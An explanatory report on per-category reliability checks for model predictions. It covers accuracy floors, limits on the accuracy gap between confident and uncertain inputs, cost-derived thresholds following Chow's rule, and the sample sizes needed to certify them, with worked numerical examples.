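# Per-category reliability checks for model predictions: accuracy floors and limits on the gap between certain and uncertain inputs

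## What a per-category reliability check decides

A per-category reliability check is a rule for deciding, for each category, whether a system may act on a model's predictions without a person reviewing them first. A category is any subset of inputs that the operator judges separately, such as a class the model can output, a topic, a type of request, or a group of people. The rule sets a minimum accuracy for each category, called the accuracy floor. Often it also limits how much lower accuracy may be on inputs where the model is uncertain than on those where it is certain. Operators need such rules because a model with high average accuracy can still do little better than guessing in some categories.

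*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents that handle business requests. A language model plays the customer, and the paper reports real counts from an audit of whether the customer's messages stuck to the available facts. Two other language models labelled a message "Ungrounded" if it contained a contradiction or an unsupported claim that mattered to the task, and "Grounded" otherwise. Two people then judged 60 messages from each group without seeing the models' labels.

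| Label from the models | Messages with this label | Messages reviewed | Reviewer A agreed | Reviewer B agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 18,106 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ungrounded | 1,227 | 60 | 32 | 30 |

If reviewer A's rates held for every message in the table, about 97% of the labels would be right. This extrapolation may be too high, since 60 out of 60 is also compatible with a true rate of about 94%. Whatever the overall accuracy, if a system deleted every message labeled "Ungrounded", about half of its deletions would be mistakes. Those errors barely affect the average because only 6% of the messages carry that label.

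### The procedure

The combined rule has no standard published form. The version below combines parts that different authors use separately, and this report calls the whole rule "the gate".

The gate needs a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely a prediction is to be right. For an image classifier, this is usually the highest probability the model assigns to any class. A language model can output a score when asked. Agreement between models can also serve as the score. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 AI security incidents into 20 categories and treated unanimous labels as the most trustworthy.

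With a score in hand, the operator works through these steps:

1. Define the categories.
2. Collect a validation sample for each one, meaning inputs like those the system will meet, together with their correct labels.
3. Choose a confidence cutoff and split each category's sample at it. The predictions above the cutoff form the certain subset and the rest form the uncertain subset.
4. Measure accuracy on both parts. The gap is accuracy on the certain subset minus accuracy on the uncertain subset.
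5. Compare the results with the floor and with the gap limit, the largest gap at which a category still passes.
6. Let the system act in the categories that pass. In the others, block automatic action and refer every input to a person or another system.

Suppose a company wants a model to route customer messages, and sets a floor of 90% and a gap limit of 15 percentage points. (In practice it would derive the floor from the cost of a wrong action against the cost of a referral, and it would allow for sampling error.) Two categories come back with these invented results:

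| Category | Right, certain subset | Right, uncertain subset | Accuracy on all inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 776 of 800 (97%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 92.6% | 22 points |
| Address changes | 744 of 800 (93%) | 176 of 200 (88%) | 92.0% | 5 points |

Both categories meet the accuracy floor. Refund requests fail the check because the accuracy gap between certain and uncertain messages exceeds the limit, even though the model is slightly more accurate on them overall than on the other category. Whether it makes sense to fail them depends on what the company does with the uncertain messages.

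The procedure doesn't require calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated when they match observed accuracy, so that predictions scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The procedure measures accuracy on each side of the cutoff directly, so a model that overstates its confidence everywhere can still pass. But the score must have enough distinct values to split the inputs, and language models often don't provide one that does. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested 25 pairings of a language model with a two-way classification benchmark. The models' stated confidence had between 1 and 13 usable levels. With so few levels, an operator who wants to act on the most confident 70% of inputs may have no cutoff that selects them. Recalibrating can't help, since it relabels the levels without adding any. Asking each model ten sub-questions and combining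 the answers gave up to 282 levels but took ten times as many calls.

### Acting on everything, or only on the certain part

An operator can use a passed category in two ways. In *blanket use*, the system acts on every input in the category, whether or not the model is certain. In *selective use*, it acts only on the inputs the model is certain about and refers the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs the system acts on. It is 100% in blanket use and would be 80% in selective use of the refund category.

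Selective use has long been studied as selective classification. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which a gating function scores each input and the model predicts or abstains depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. A stricter threshold generally raises accuracy but reduces coverage. *Precise classification of low quality G-banded Chromosome Images by reliability metrics* (Moattari, 2022) applies the idea label by label for laboratories with poor imaging equipment. For each of 24 chromosome classes, the cutoff is the average reliability score of correctly classified examples. The method labels images that score below the cutoff "uncertain" and sends them to the human operator.

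The two uses call for different floors. In blanket use, the floor naturally applies to accuracy on all inputs in the category, since the system will act on all of them. A cautious operator might instead apply it to the uncertain subset, to ensure that even the least certain predictions are good enough to act on. Refund requests would fail a 90% floor on that subset, as would address changes, at 88%. In selective use, neither figure matters much, and the floor belongs on the certain subset. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) sets a requirement of this kind. In its experiments, accuracy must reach 0.95 for every class among predictions to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.95.

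Selective use also changes how to interpret the gap. The 22-point gap in refund requests is desirable here because it means the score separates out the messages the model gets wrong, and the system would be 97% accurate on the messages it acts on. The address category would reach only 93% at the same coverage, so a gap limit of 15 points would block the better of the two categories. Gap limits are mainly suited to blanket use, where a wide gap means that accuracy will drop if uncertain inputs become more common.

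### Why the gate must use the predicted class

When the categories are classes, "accuracy on trucks" can mean two things. Recall is the share of real trucks that the model labels as trucks. Precision is the share of its "truck" labels that are right. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how far they can separate, with a classifier that saw 90 training images of trucks and 400 of every other class. The model missed most trucks and usually called them automobiles. The following counts are invented but follow that pattern, with 200 images of each class:

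| True class | Predicted automobile | Predicted truck | Predicted ship | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 192 | 2 | 6 | 96% |
| Truck | 110 | 84 | 6 | 42% |
| Ship | 4 | 0 | 196 | 98% |
| **Precision** | 63% | 98% | 94% | |

A gate with a 90% floor on recall would approve automobiles and block trucks, and a gate with the same floor on precision would do the reverse. A live system can use only the precision gate, because it has to act on the model's label without knowing the true one. It can act on the label "truck", but an "automobile" label has a 37% chance of being wrong, even though the model finds nearly all real automobiles.

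Recall still matters because of the 116 trucks that the model classified as something else. An operator can audit those errors once true labels arrive, and *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* sets its 0.95 requirement by true class as well as by predicted class. Grouping inputs by topic, customer region or type of request doesn't require true labels, as long as the system knows those categories before it acts.

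Precision, unlike recall, depends on the mix of inputs. If the test set had held 20 trucks instead of 200 and the model had mislabeled the same share of them, the precision of "automobile" would have been about 93% and the class would have passed. So the validation sample has to reflect the mix of inputs the system will receive, at least within each predicted label. The reviewers in *One Success Isn't Reliability* drew equal numbers from each label. That is a good way to estimate precision per label, but the 78% agreement across their 120 cases is a poor estimate of agreement on the full set of messages, where "Grounded" labels dominate.

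Precision can vary widely between labels in real use. Lambros and Wilson checked their incident labels by hand and estimated a precision of 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, but 13% for weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings. They attributed the differences to how clearly each category's definition separates it from similar categories. This suggests that when a category fails the check, an operator should examine its definition before concluding that the model is at fault.

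### How the gate differs from a single confidence cutoff

In the simpler and more common arrangement, the operator picks one cutoff for all categories, and the system acts on any prediction above it. *Sem-Detect* (2026) does this to sort peer reviews into human-written, AI-generated and AI-polished. With a cutoff of 0.80, it classifies 79% of reviews automatically, at 94.7% accuracy, and the rest go to manual review. That is enough for many purposes, but the 94.7% average doesn't show how often the label "AI-generated" is right, and someone might base an accusation on that label.

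Anyone who uses a single cutoff assumes that a given score means the same thing whichever class the model predicts. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give a counterexample. A model predicts disease 1 for half of all patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with confidence 0.6. The disease 1 predictions are right 20% of the time, and the disease 2 predictions are always right. The average accuracy is 60%, so the scores are calibrated in the usual sense, but 0.6 is the wrong accuracy for both groups. No cutoff can separate the groups, because every patient has the same score, but a gate that uses the predicted class can.

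A milder version occurs in real models. Gupta and Ramdas tested a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on photographs from ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average accuracy matched average confidence almost exactly. But within that range, accuracy was about 20% when the model predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. The discrepancy affected few images, because confidence was above 0.9 for about 92% of the test set, but it would matter more for a model that is often uncertain.

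The same thing happens with groups that cut across the classes. Erik Jones and colleagues, describing their 2021 research for the Stanford AI Lab, considered a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Abstaining on low-confidence images raised the model's average accuracy. But because it had learned to use chest drains as a sign of fluid, abstaining hardly helped with patients who had fluid but no drain yet, and who were still waiting for treatment.

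One remedy is to set a separate confidence cutoff for each category. *DRAGON* (2026), a system that assigns topics to software repositories, tunes one cutoff per topic on a validation set because confidence is distributed differently from topic to topic. This does part of what a reliability check does, but tuning always produces a cutoff, even for a category that isn't fit for automatic action at any available cutoff. A reliability check can exclude such a category from automatic action altogether.

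### "Easy" and "hard" have more than one meaning

So far, the split inside each category has used the model's own confidence. People also call inputs easy or hard based on whether human labellers agree on them, or on whether someone has rated them as simple or difficult. These three ways of splitting inputs often don't match, even roughly.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image classifiers with the votes of many human labellers. All eight models gave the same answer while the people were divided on 5,044 of 10,000 everyday photographs and 1,195 of 3,572 pictures of facial expressions. They regard these cases as critical failures because a person would have asked for a second opinion. That seems too strong for an accuracy check on the photographs, since the majority of the models was wrong on only 8 of the 5,044, and a single dissenter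 among about 50 labellers counted as division. The 103 errors on the faces, about 9%, are more worrying. Even on the faces, disagreement among the models helped identify likely errors, as the error rate was 36% where both models and people were divided.

On text tasks, only some measures of difficulty track how well models perform. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, found that disagreement among labellers lined up with models' confidence and correctness on a dataset of sentence pairs, while sentence length and readability predicted almost nothing. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question is for them. School grade and expert ratings had little consistent relation to that estimate, and the number of reasoning steps correlated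 with it at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found somewhat better agreement on competition mathematics, where human-derived difficulty correlated at 0.35 and 0.54 with the share of models that fail.

A gap measured on one split therefore can't stand in for a gap measured on another, and the two may have different causes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three trained people apply the same coding rules to political texts. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models matched a held-out person on about 89% of texts where the other two people agreed, and on 66% where they didn't. Because the people also disagreed with each other on the second group of texts, the 23-point gap isn't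 by itself evidence of a serious weakness in the models. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of rules, agreement rose among the people and for most of the recent models. An operator who had blocked that category and looked for a better model would have left the vague rules unfixed.

The choice of split also limits how the operator can use it. A system can compute a confidence score for every new input, so a split by confidence works for both blanket and selective use. A split by human agreement requires a panel to label each input, which is impractical for incoming messages, so it is mostly useful for auditing a category before approval.

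## What accuracy floors and gap limits imply when accuracy is known exactly

An operator who knew a model's accuracy exactly would still have to choose an accuracy floor and a gap limit. A short calculation shows what a gap limit protects against, and that a separate floor on the uncertain subset can give the same protection.

### The arithmetic of the gap

Let *C* be accuracy on the certain subset of a category, *U* accuracy on the uncertain subset, and *s* the share of inputs that are certain. Overall accuracy *A* is the weighted average of the two, and the gap *G* is the difference between them:

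*A* = *sC* + (1 − *s*)*U*

*G* = *C* − *U*

Replacing *C* with *U* + *G* in the first line gives *A* = *U* + *sG*, or

*U* = *A* − *sG*

A model can meet a floor on overall accuracy and still fail often on uncertain inputs. If 80% of inputs are certain, one extra percentage point of accuracy on them makes up for a loss of four points on the rest.

By the same equation, if *C* and *U* stay the same and *s* changes, overall accuracy changes by *G* times the change in *s*. For example, if a category has 95% accuracy on certain inputs and 70% on uncertain ones, and 80% of its inputs are certain, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. If the certain share drops to 50%, overall accuracy falls to 0.825. This 7.5-point drop is the 25-point gap times the 30-point change in the certain share, so a category with no gap would have stayed at 90%.

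The best argument for a gap limit is that the mix of inputs can change after validation. A new product or a change of policy can bring in many more unusual requests than the validation sample contained. In the earlier example, the model is slightly more accurate on refund requests than on address changes when 80% of messages are certain. Once the certain share drops below about 76%, it is more accurate on address changes, and at 50% its accuracy is 90.5% on address changes and 86% on refund requests.

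A floor and a gap limit together also put a lower bound on accuracy for uncertain inputs. If *A* is at least 90% and *G* is at most 10 points, with 80% of inputs certain, then *U* is at least 0.90 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 82%. As long as *C* and *U* hold steady, overall accuracy can't fall below 82% even if every future input is uncertain. They may not hold steady, since new uncertain inputs can be harder than the old ones, and only tests under changed inputs can show whether they are.

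### How a gap limit can reject the better model

In selective use, a gap limit can block the better of two categories, as with the refund requests, or the better of two models. Take a category where 80% of inputs are certain. Model X is right on 99% of certain inputs and 54% of uncertain ones, while Model Y is right on 90% of both. Both models have an overall accuracy of 90%. A gap limit of 10 points rejects X, whose gap is 45 points, and approves Y.

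That verdict is defensible in blanket use, because the two models currently make the same number of errors and X's accuracy is more sensitive to changes in the mix of inputs. X is much better in selective use, where it makes errors on 1% of the inputs it handles, compared with 10% for Y.

This conflict doesn't depend on the numbers. Rearranging the equations gives *C* = *A* + (1 − *s*)*G*. For a fixed overall accuracy and a fixed coverage, then, the only way to be more accurate on the inputs the system keeps is to have a wider gap. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, work out the best that any confidence score could do, by supposing that it ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. With 90% overall accuracy and 80% coverage, such a score would make the certain subset 100% accurate. All the errors would fall in the uncertain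 subset, which would be 50% accurate, and the gap would be 50 points. Model X is close to this ideal, and a gap limit counts that against it. (Rabanser and Papernot use the phrase "selective classification gap" for the shortfall from the ideal, which is 1 point for X and 10 for Y. That gap should be small.)

Calibrated scores match observed accuracy at every confidence level, so accuracy on each subset, certain or uncertain, equals the mean confidence there. For a calibrated model, the gap is therefore the mean confidence of the certain subset minus that of the uncertain subset. It measures how widely the scores are spread, and a model that correctly separates its safe predictions from its doubtful ones will have a large gap.

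A tight gap limit can therefore favor confidence scores that carry no information. An operator could make model X pass the check by randomly shuffling its confidence scores among the inputs. The predictions would stay the same, accuracy would be 90% on both subsets, and the gap would be zero. But the system could no longer use the scores to select which inputs to refer.

Most ordinary recalibration methods stretch or compress the scores while keeping them in nearly the same order, and Rabanser and Papernot show that this does little for selective accuracy. If the operator sets the cutoff to keep a fixed share of inputs, recalibration leaves almost the same inputs in each subset, so the gap barely changes. If the cutoff is a fixed number such as 0.8, recalibration can move inputs across it and change the measured gap, even though the model's answers don't change.

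It is more useful to compare the gap with the difference in mean confidence, as the identity above suggests. Suppose the refund model's mean confidence were 97% on certain messages and 85% on uncertain ones. That difference is 12 points, but the measured gap is 22. The extra 10 points come from overconfidence on uncertain messages, where the model is right only 75% of the time. This overconfidence is a fault, and it would distort any rule that relies on the scores. If mean confidence on those messages were 75% instead, the gap would still be 22 points, but the difference in mean confidence would match it.

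### Passing the check by getting worse

A gap has two ends, and lowering the top one closes it as surely as raising the bottom one. Suppose a company has a floor of 90%, a gap limit of 10 points, and two models to choose from:

| | Certain inputs (80%) | Uncertain inputs (20%) | Overall | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 99% | 85% | 96.2% | 14 points | Fails |
| Cheaper model | 93% | 84% | 91.2% | 9 points | Passes |

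The cheaper model is worse than the current one on both subsets. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) calls a choice Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve results for one group without making them worse for another. Choosing the cheaper model is therefore inefficient, yet the gate passes it and blocks the current one. The floor on overall accuracy limits how much worse the passing model can be, but it doesn't prevent this outcome when the better model is well above the floor.

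Philosophers call this levelling down, a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in software meant to make models fair to different groups of people. They ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with decision trees deep enough to tell the groups apart, and enforced three measures of equality in turn. Each time, the gap narrowed partly because the group that had been doing better did worse. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for image classifiers evened out recall by lowering average recall for every group.

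This can happen without anyone intending it. Mittelstadt and colleagues trace it to the way developers select models, requiring equality between groups and then maximizing accuracy. Developers lose the least accuracy by flipping the predictions the model is least sure of, in both groups, since many of those were wrong anyway. In their example of a lung cancer screening system with lower recall for Black patients, a developer first flips some doubtful "low risk" predictions for those patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by flipping doubtful "high risk" predictions for white patients to "low risk", which misses more cancers and helps no one. Fairness reports often give only the difference between groups, so readers can't see that the gap closed partly because recall fell for white patients.

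Their examples concern groups of people, where the case for closing a gap is stronger. A model that is less accurate on ambiguous messages than on clear ones is not obviously unfair, and the same customer may send both. If most of the uncertain messages come from one group, such as people writing in a second language, the operator should measure accuracy for that group directly. Mittelstadt and colleagues do allow some exceptions. One is that holding back a system that works well for most customers can pressure its owner to fix it for the rest. A gap limit could serve that purpose if accuracy on the uncertain inputs can be improved.

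Often a model can't be made more accurate on uncertain inputs. Brom and Weigang (2026) prove in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that no decision rule can be more accurate on a set of inputs than the information in those inputs allows. If a customer writes only "it never came", and half of such customers want a refund and half want a new delivery, no model can route these messages with more than 50% accuracy. The operator can get more information, for instance by asking the customer, or merge the two categories. Otherwise, the model can meet a gap limit only by becoming less accurate on the clear messages.

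### A separate floor on the uncertain subset

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality requirements with minimum rates that every group must reach. They compared the two approaches on a standard dataset of census records, where the original model gave positive decisions to men more often than to women. Requiring equal rates lowered the men's rate, while raising a required minimum increased the women's rate until it matched the men's and then increased both together. For the same degree of equality, minimum rates usually reduced overall accuracy more than equality requirements did.

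The counterpart here is a floor on *U*, which can replace the gap limit without weakening the protection. As shown above, a 90% floor on overall accuracy and a 10-point gap limit guarantee at least 82% on the uncertain subset when 80% of inputs are certain. If the operator drops the gap limit and requires 82% on that subset directly, every category that passed the old rule still passes. The only categories added are ones the gap limit rejected for their wider gaps, even though they are at least 82% accurate on uncertain inputs. They are more accurate on certain inputs, so their overall accuracy can't fall below 82% whatever the mix.

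The new rule gives sensible results in the earlier cases. It blocks the category with 95% and 70% accuracy, which had made a gap limit look necessary. It approves both the company's current model, at 99% and 85%, and the cheaper one, so the company can pick the better of the two. It blocks model X for blanket use, which is right if the operator wants protection against a change in the mix. In selective use, where the floor belongs on *C*, X passes a 95% floor and Y fails it.

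A direct floor is also more consistent across categories, because the protection a gap limit gives depends on *s*. With the same 90% floor and 10-point limit, the lowest possible accuracy on uncertain inputs is 85% in a category where half the inputs are certain, and 80.5% in one where 95% are. Being rarer at the moment is no reason to hold uncertain inputs to a lower standard. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) makes a related case for "non-compensatory" gates, in which a high average can't make up for failures on critical items such as amounts and account numbers. Unlike a floor on the average, a floor on each subset is non-compensatory in this sense.

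Some operators may want to keep a gap limit anyway, because regulators or customers expect one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an equality rule can't cause levelling down if no group may fall below its own baseline. In the company's case, a baseline of 99% on certain inputs would stop the cheaper model from passing. But the current model would still fail the gap limit until its accuracy on uncertain inputs reached 89%, and the company would have to do without automation in the meantime.

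The remaining argument for a gap limit is that it makes accuracy more predictable when the mix of inputs changes. If the certain share drops from 80% to 50%, the current model loses 4.2 points of accuracy and the cheaper one loses 2.7. That difference might matter to a team that has hired just enough staff to correct errors. But the current model would still be at 92% and the cheaper one at 88.5%, so choosing the steadier model means accepting more errors under either mix. The gap seems more useful as a diagnostic of how sensitive a category's accuracy is to its mix of inputs than as a condition for approval. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly conclude that measures of equality between groups are helpful as warnings but risky as criteria for choosing models.

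### Deriving a floor from costs

The floors so far have been round numbers, but an operator who can estimate the costs of errors and reviews can calculate a floor from them. Suppose a review costs 2 and an error costs 40, in any unit. If a prediction has a probability *p* of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 40, and sending it for review costs 2. Acting has the lower expected cost when 1 − *p* is below 2/40, or when *p* is above 95%.

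This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines for reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. He set it out in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and developed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both. In the 1957 paper the machine should accept a character only if its probability of being right is at least

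(cost of an error − cost of a rejection) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

With costs of 40, 2 and 0 this is 38/40, or 95%. The 1970 paper expresses the same rule as the highest acceptable chance of error, here 5%, and proves that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections. It also proves that the error rate among accepted inputs can't exceed 5%, because no accepted input has a higher chance of error than that, and that rejections bring diminishing returns. The inputs most likely to be errors are rejected first, and once the cutoff reaches 95%, rejecting another 100 inputs prevents only about 5 errors. Those 5 errors would have cost 200, the same as the 100 reviews.

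With two possible labels, the more likely one always has at least a 50% chance of being correct. So if an error is less than twice as bad as a review, under the same rule the system should act on every prediction and refer none.

Researchers now use the same reasoning to score language models. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes tests in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in advance. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its probability of being right exceeds *t*. For a threshold of 95%, the penalty is 19 points. The costs above have the same 19-to-1 ratio, since a wrong automatic action loses 38 compared with a review and a correct one saves 2.

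Reviewers make mistakes too, which lowers the floor. In Lonkar's version, the system should refer an input when its probability of being right is below 1 − (reviewer's error rate) − (cost of review / cost of error). If reviewers are wrong 3% of the time, the floor drops from 95% to 92%.

The floor also differs between categories, because some errors are more serious than others. Chow noted in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk might be less serious than reading it as a nine. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts each day whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. In the paper's illustrative costs, a missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3, and an expert review costs 1. If reviewers are perfect, the system should act on a "safe" prediction only if the chance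 of error is below 1%, but it can act on a "too warm" prediction if the chance of error is up to 33%. The floors are therefore 99% and about 67%, so a single floor would be far off for at least one of the two categories.

All of these results hold only if the probabilities are correct. For this reason, *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which applies Chow's rule to agents that query medical databases, calibrates the scores first. Chow's 1970 paper shows how to calculate the error rate from the scores, without checking any answers. That works only if the scores are accurate, and one reason to collect a validation sample is to check whether they are.

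A very high accuracy floor is demanding because the system must recognize a very small chance of error. For the 99% floor that Yu and colleagues applied, that chance was 1%. They built a second estimate of the chance of error from six kinds of signal, but had only 1,195 examples from which to learn it. The new estimate ranked likely errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but it did worse in use. Over 1,208 test days, the average loss, measured in reviews, was 0.567 per day with the new estimate and 0.416 with Chow's rule applied to plain confidence.

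### From single inputs to a category average

Chow's rule applies to one input at a time, whereas a floor in a reliability check applies to the average accuracy over a category or subset. Whether the 95% figure also applies to that average depends on what the operator can do with the category.

If the system must either act on every input in a category or refer every one, the break-even accuracy for a single input also applies to the category's average. Expected costs add up, so 100 inputs with an average accuracy of *A* cost 100 × (1 − *A*) × 40 if the system acts and 200 if it refers them. Acting is therefore cheaper when *A* is above 95%, however the errors are spread within the category, as long as they all cost the same. If errors on uncertain inputs cost more, perhaps because unusual refund requests involve larger sums, the category needs a higher average accuracy to break even.

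Once the operator can refer part of a category, the average is no longer enough. Here are the costs per 100 inputs for models X and Y, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes:

| Model | Act on everything | Refer the uncertain 20% | Refer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (99% and 54%) | 400 | 72 | 200 |
| Y (90% and 90%) | 400 | 360 | 200 |

Both models fail a 95% floor on overall accuracy, and if the operator then refers every input, each costs 200. That is the best option for Y, but for X it costs 128 more than automating the certain subset and referring the rest. The floor can also lead the operator to automate inputs that should be referred. A category with 98% accuracy on the certain 90% of its inputs and 78% on the rest averages 96% and passes the floor. Acting on all of it costs 160 per 100 inputs, while referring the uncertain tenth would cut the cost to 92.

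Moving the floor to the certain subset helps, but the subset's accuracy is also an average. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, 60 have a 99% chance of being right, 20 have a 90% chance, and the rest have lower chances. If the operator sets the cutoff low enough to include the first 80, the certain subset passes with an accuracy of almost 97%. Yet the 20 inputs at 90% have an expected cost of 80 if the system acts on them and 40 if people review them. The subset passes despite these inputs because the other 60 raise its average. To minimize cost, the operator should apply the 95% floor to the least certain input that the system keeps, and the subset as a whole will then average more than 95%. Applying the floor to the subset's average instead determines how many inputs the system can take on while keeping a promise about its overall accuracy. Brom and Weigang treat these as separate aims, and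 an operator should know which one the floor is meant to serve.

Applying the rule to single inputs requires scores that mean the same thing in every category. Scores can be calibrated on average without meeting this requirement, as in Gupta and Ramdas's example of the two diseases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. The alternative is to recalibrate the scores within each category and keep one cutoff. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found almost no difference between the two methods in a worked example. With the loss from an error set at 1, acting on everything gave a loss of 0.306 per item, and each method reduced the loss by up to 0.028 compared with a single cutoff on the original scores.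 The results are similar because recalibrating within a category keeps its inputs in the same order, so one cutoff on the new scores corresponds to a different cutoff for each category on the original scores.

Chow's rule also assumes there are always enough reviewers. Yu and colleagues show that when there aren't, the operator should refer the inputs on which a review saves the most. At the costs used here, reviewing an uncertain refund request, where the model is 75% accurate, saves 0.25 × 40 − 2 = 8 on average. Reviewing an uncertain address change, where the model is 88% accurate, saves 2.8. Both accuracies are below the 95% floor, but a team that can't review all these inputs should start with the refunds.

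## How much labelled data a floor or a gap limit needs

The calculations so far assumed that a category's true accuracy is known. In practice an operator estimates it from a validation sample, and the estimate can be several points too high or too low by chance. A rare category may have only a few dozen labelled examples, so whether it passes the check can depend as much on chance as on the model.

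### Passing a floor by luck

Suppose the operator labels *n* random inputs from a category, and the model has a true accuracy of *p*, so that it gets each input right with probability *p*. The number of correct predictions, *X*, then follows a binomial distribution:

P(*X* = *k*) = (*n* choose *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* predictions are correct. The formula assumes that the examples are independent. Fifty messages from five customers give the operator less information than fifty from fifty customers.

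A category with a true accuracy of 85% has a 22% chance of passing a 90% floor when it is tested on 50 examples. This is the probability that the model gets at least 45 of them right. An operator with 20 such categories would approve between four and five of them on average, though none has a true accuracy of 90%. The chance of approving at least one is over 99%.

The categories that pass this way would have an average measured accuracy of about 91.6%, which would fall to 85% on fresh data. The drop would happen even if the inputs had not changed, because these categories passed on lucky samples and that luck would not carry over to new samples. The drop is smaller when true accuracies vary widely between categories, because a high measured accuracy is then better evidence of a high true accuracy. Some drop is likely whenever an operator selects categories for their high measured accuracy.

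Choosing the best of several prompts or cutoffs on the same sample used to measure accuracy also inflates the result. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which studies language models that screen for attacks, therefore divides the labelled data into three parts, one to generate candidate prompts, one to certify and choose between them, and one used only to evaluate the final choice.

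### Applying the floor to a lower bound

The usual remedy is to compare the floor with a lower confidence bound, a value that true accuracy exceeds with a stated level of confidence. For right-or-wrong predictions, the standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the binomial distribution directly. If the model gets 45 of 50 right, the 95% lower bound is the true accuracy at which the probability of getting 45 or more right would be 5%. This bound is about 80%, so the sample supports only the claim that true accuracy is above that level.

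The bound is a quantile of the Beta distribution, which a spreadsheet can compute as BETA.INV(0.05, *X*, *n* − *X* + 1). *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a short proof that the bound exceeds the true accuracy in fewer than 5% of samples, for any sample size and any true accuracy. The bound is slightly cautious because *X* can only be a whole number.

The number of labelled samples needed is easiest to calculate when the model makes no errors. A model with 95% accuracy gets *n* predictions in a row right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. So 59 correct predictions in a row support a 95% floor at 95% confidence. A 99% floor needs 299. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026), a mathematical paper on certifying the stability of simplified models, gives a general formula. If there are no failures, ln(1/β)/ε samples are enough to show that the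 failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. At 95% confidence, that is about 3 divided by the error rate the operator will accept, or 3,000 samples for a 99.9% floor.

These are minimum figures, since one error raises the requirement for a 95% floor from 59 examples to 93, and a second raises it to 124. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 95% can almost never be shown to meet a 95% floor. Its true accuracy has to be above the floor, and the sample has to be large enough to detect the difference. The table gives the chance that a category passes a 90% floor under three rules.

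| True accuracy | Measured accuracy, 50 examples (45 right needed) | Lower bound, 50 examples (49 needed) | Lower bound, 200 examples (188 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 62% | 3% | 3% |
| 95% | 96% | 28% | 80% |
| 98% | over 99% | 74% | over 99% |

With 50 labelled examples, using the lower bound prevents nearly all lucky passes but also fails most categories with 95% accuracy. With 200 examples, four in five of those categories pass. The required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin between a category's accuracy and the floor, so a category with 92% accuracy needs about 1,300 examples for the same 80% chance of passing. The refund and address categories from the earlier example, with accuracies of 92.6% and 92.0%, pass a 90% floor on their lower bounds only because the company labelled 1,000 messages in each.

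### Why gaps need more data than floors

Chance errors in both measured accuracies add to the uncertainty of the gap. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is

√[ *C*(1 − *C*)/*n*₁ + *U*(1 − *U*)/*n*₂ ]

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of certain and uncertain examples. With 100 examples in each subset and accuracies of 95% and 85%, this is 4.2 points, and the 95% interval is about 10 ± 8 points. The true gap could be 2 points or 18, so this sample can't settle whether the category meets a limit of 5 or of 15. Averaging the two subsets instead of subtracting one from the other halves the uncertainty, so the same 200 examples give overall accuracy to within 4 points.

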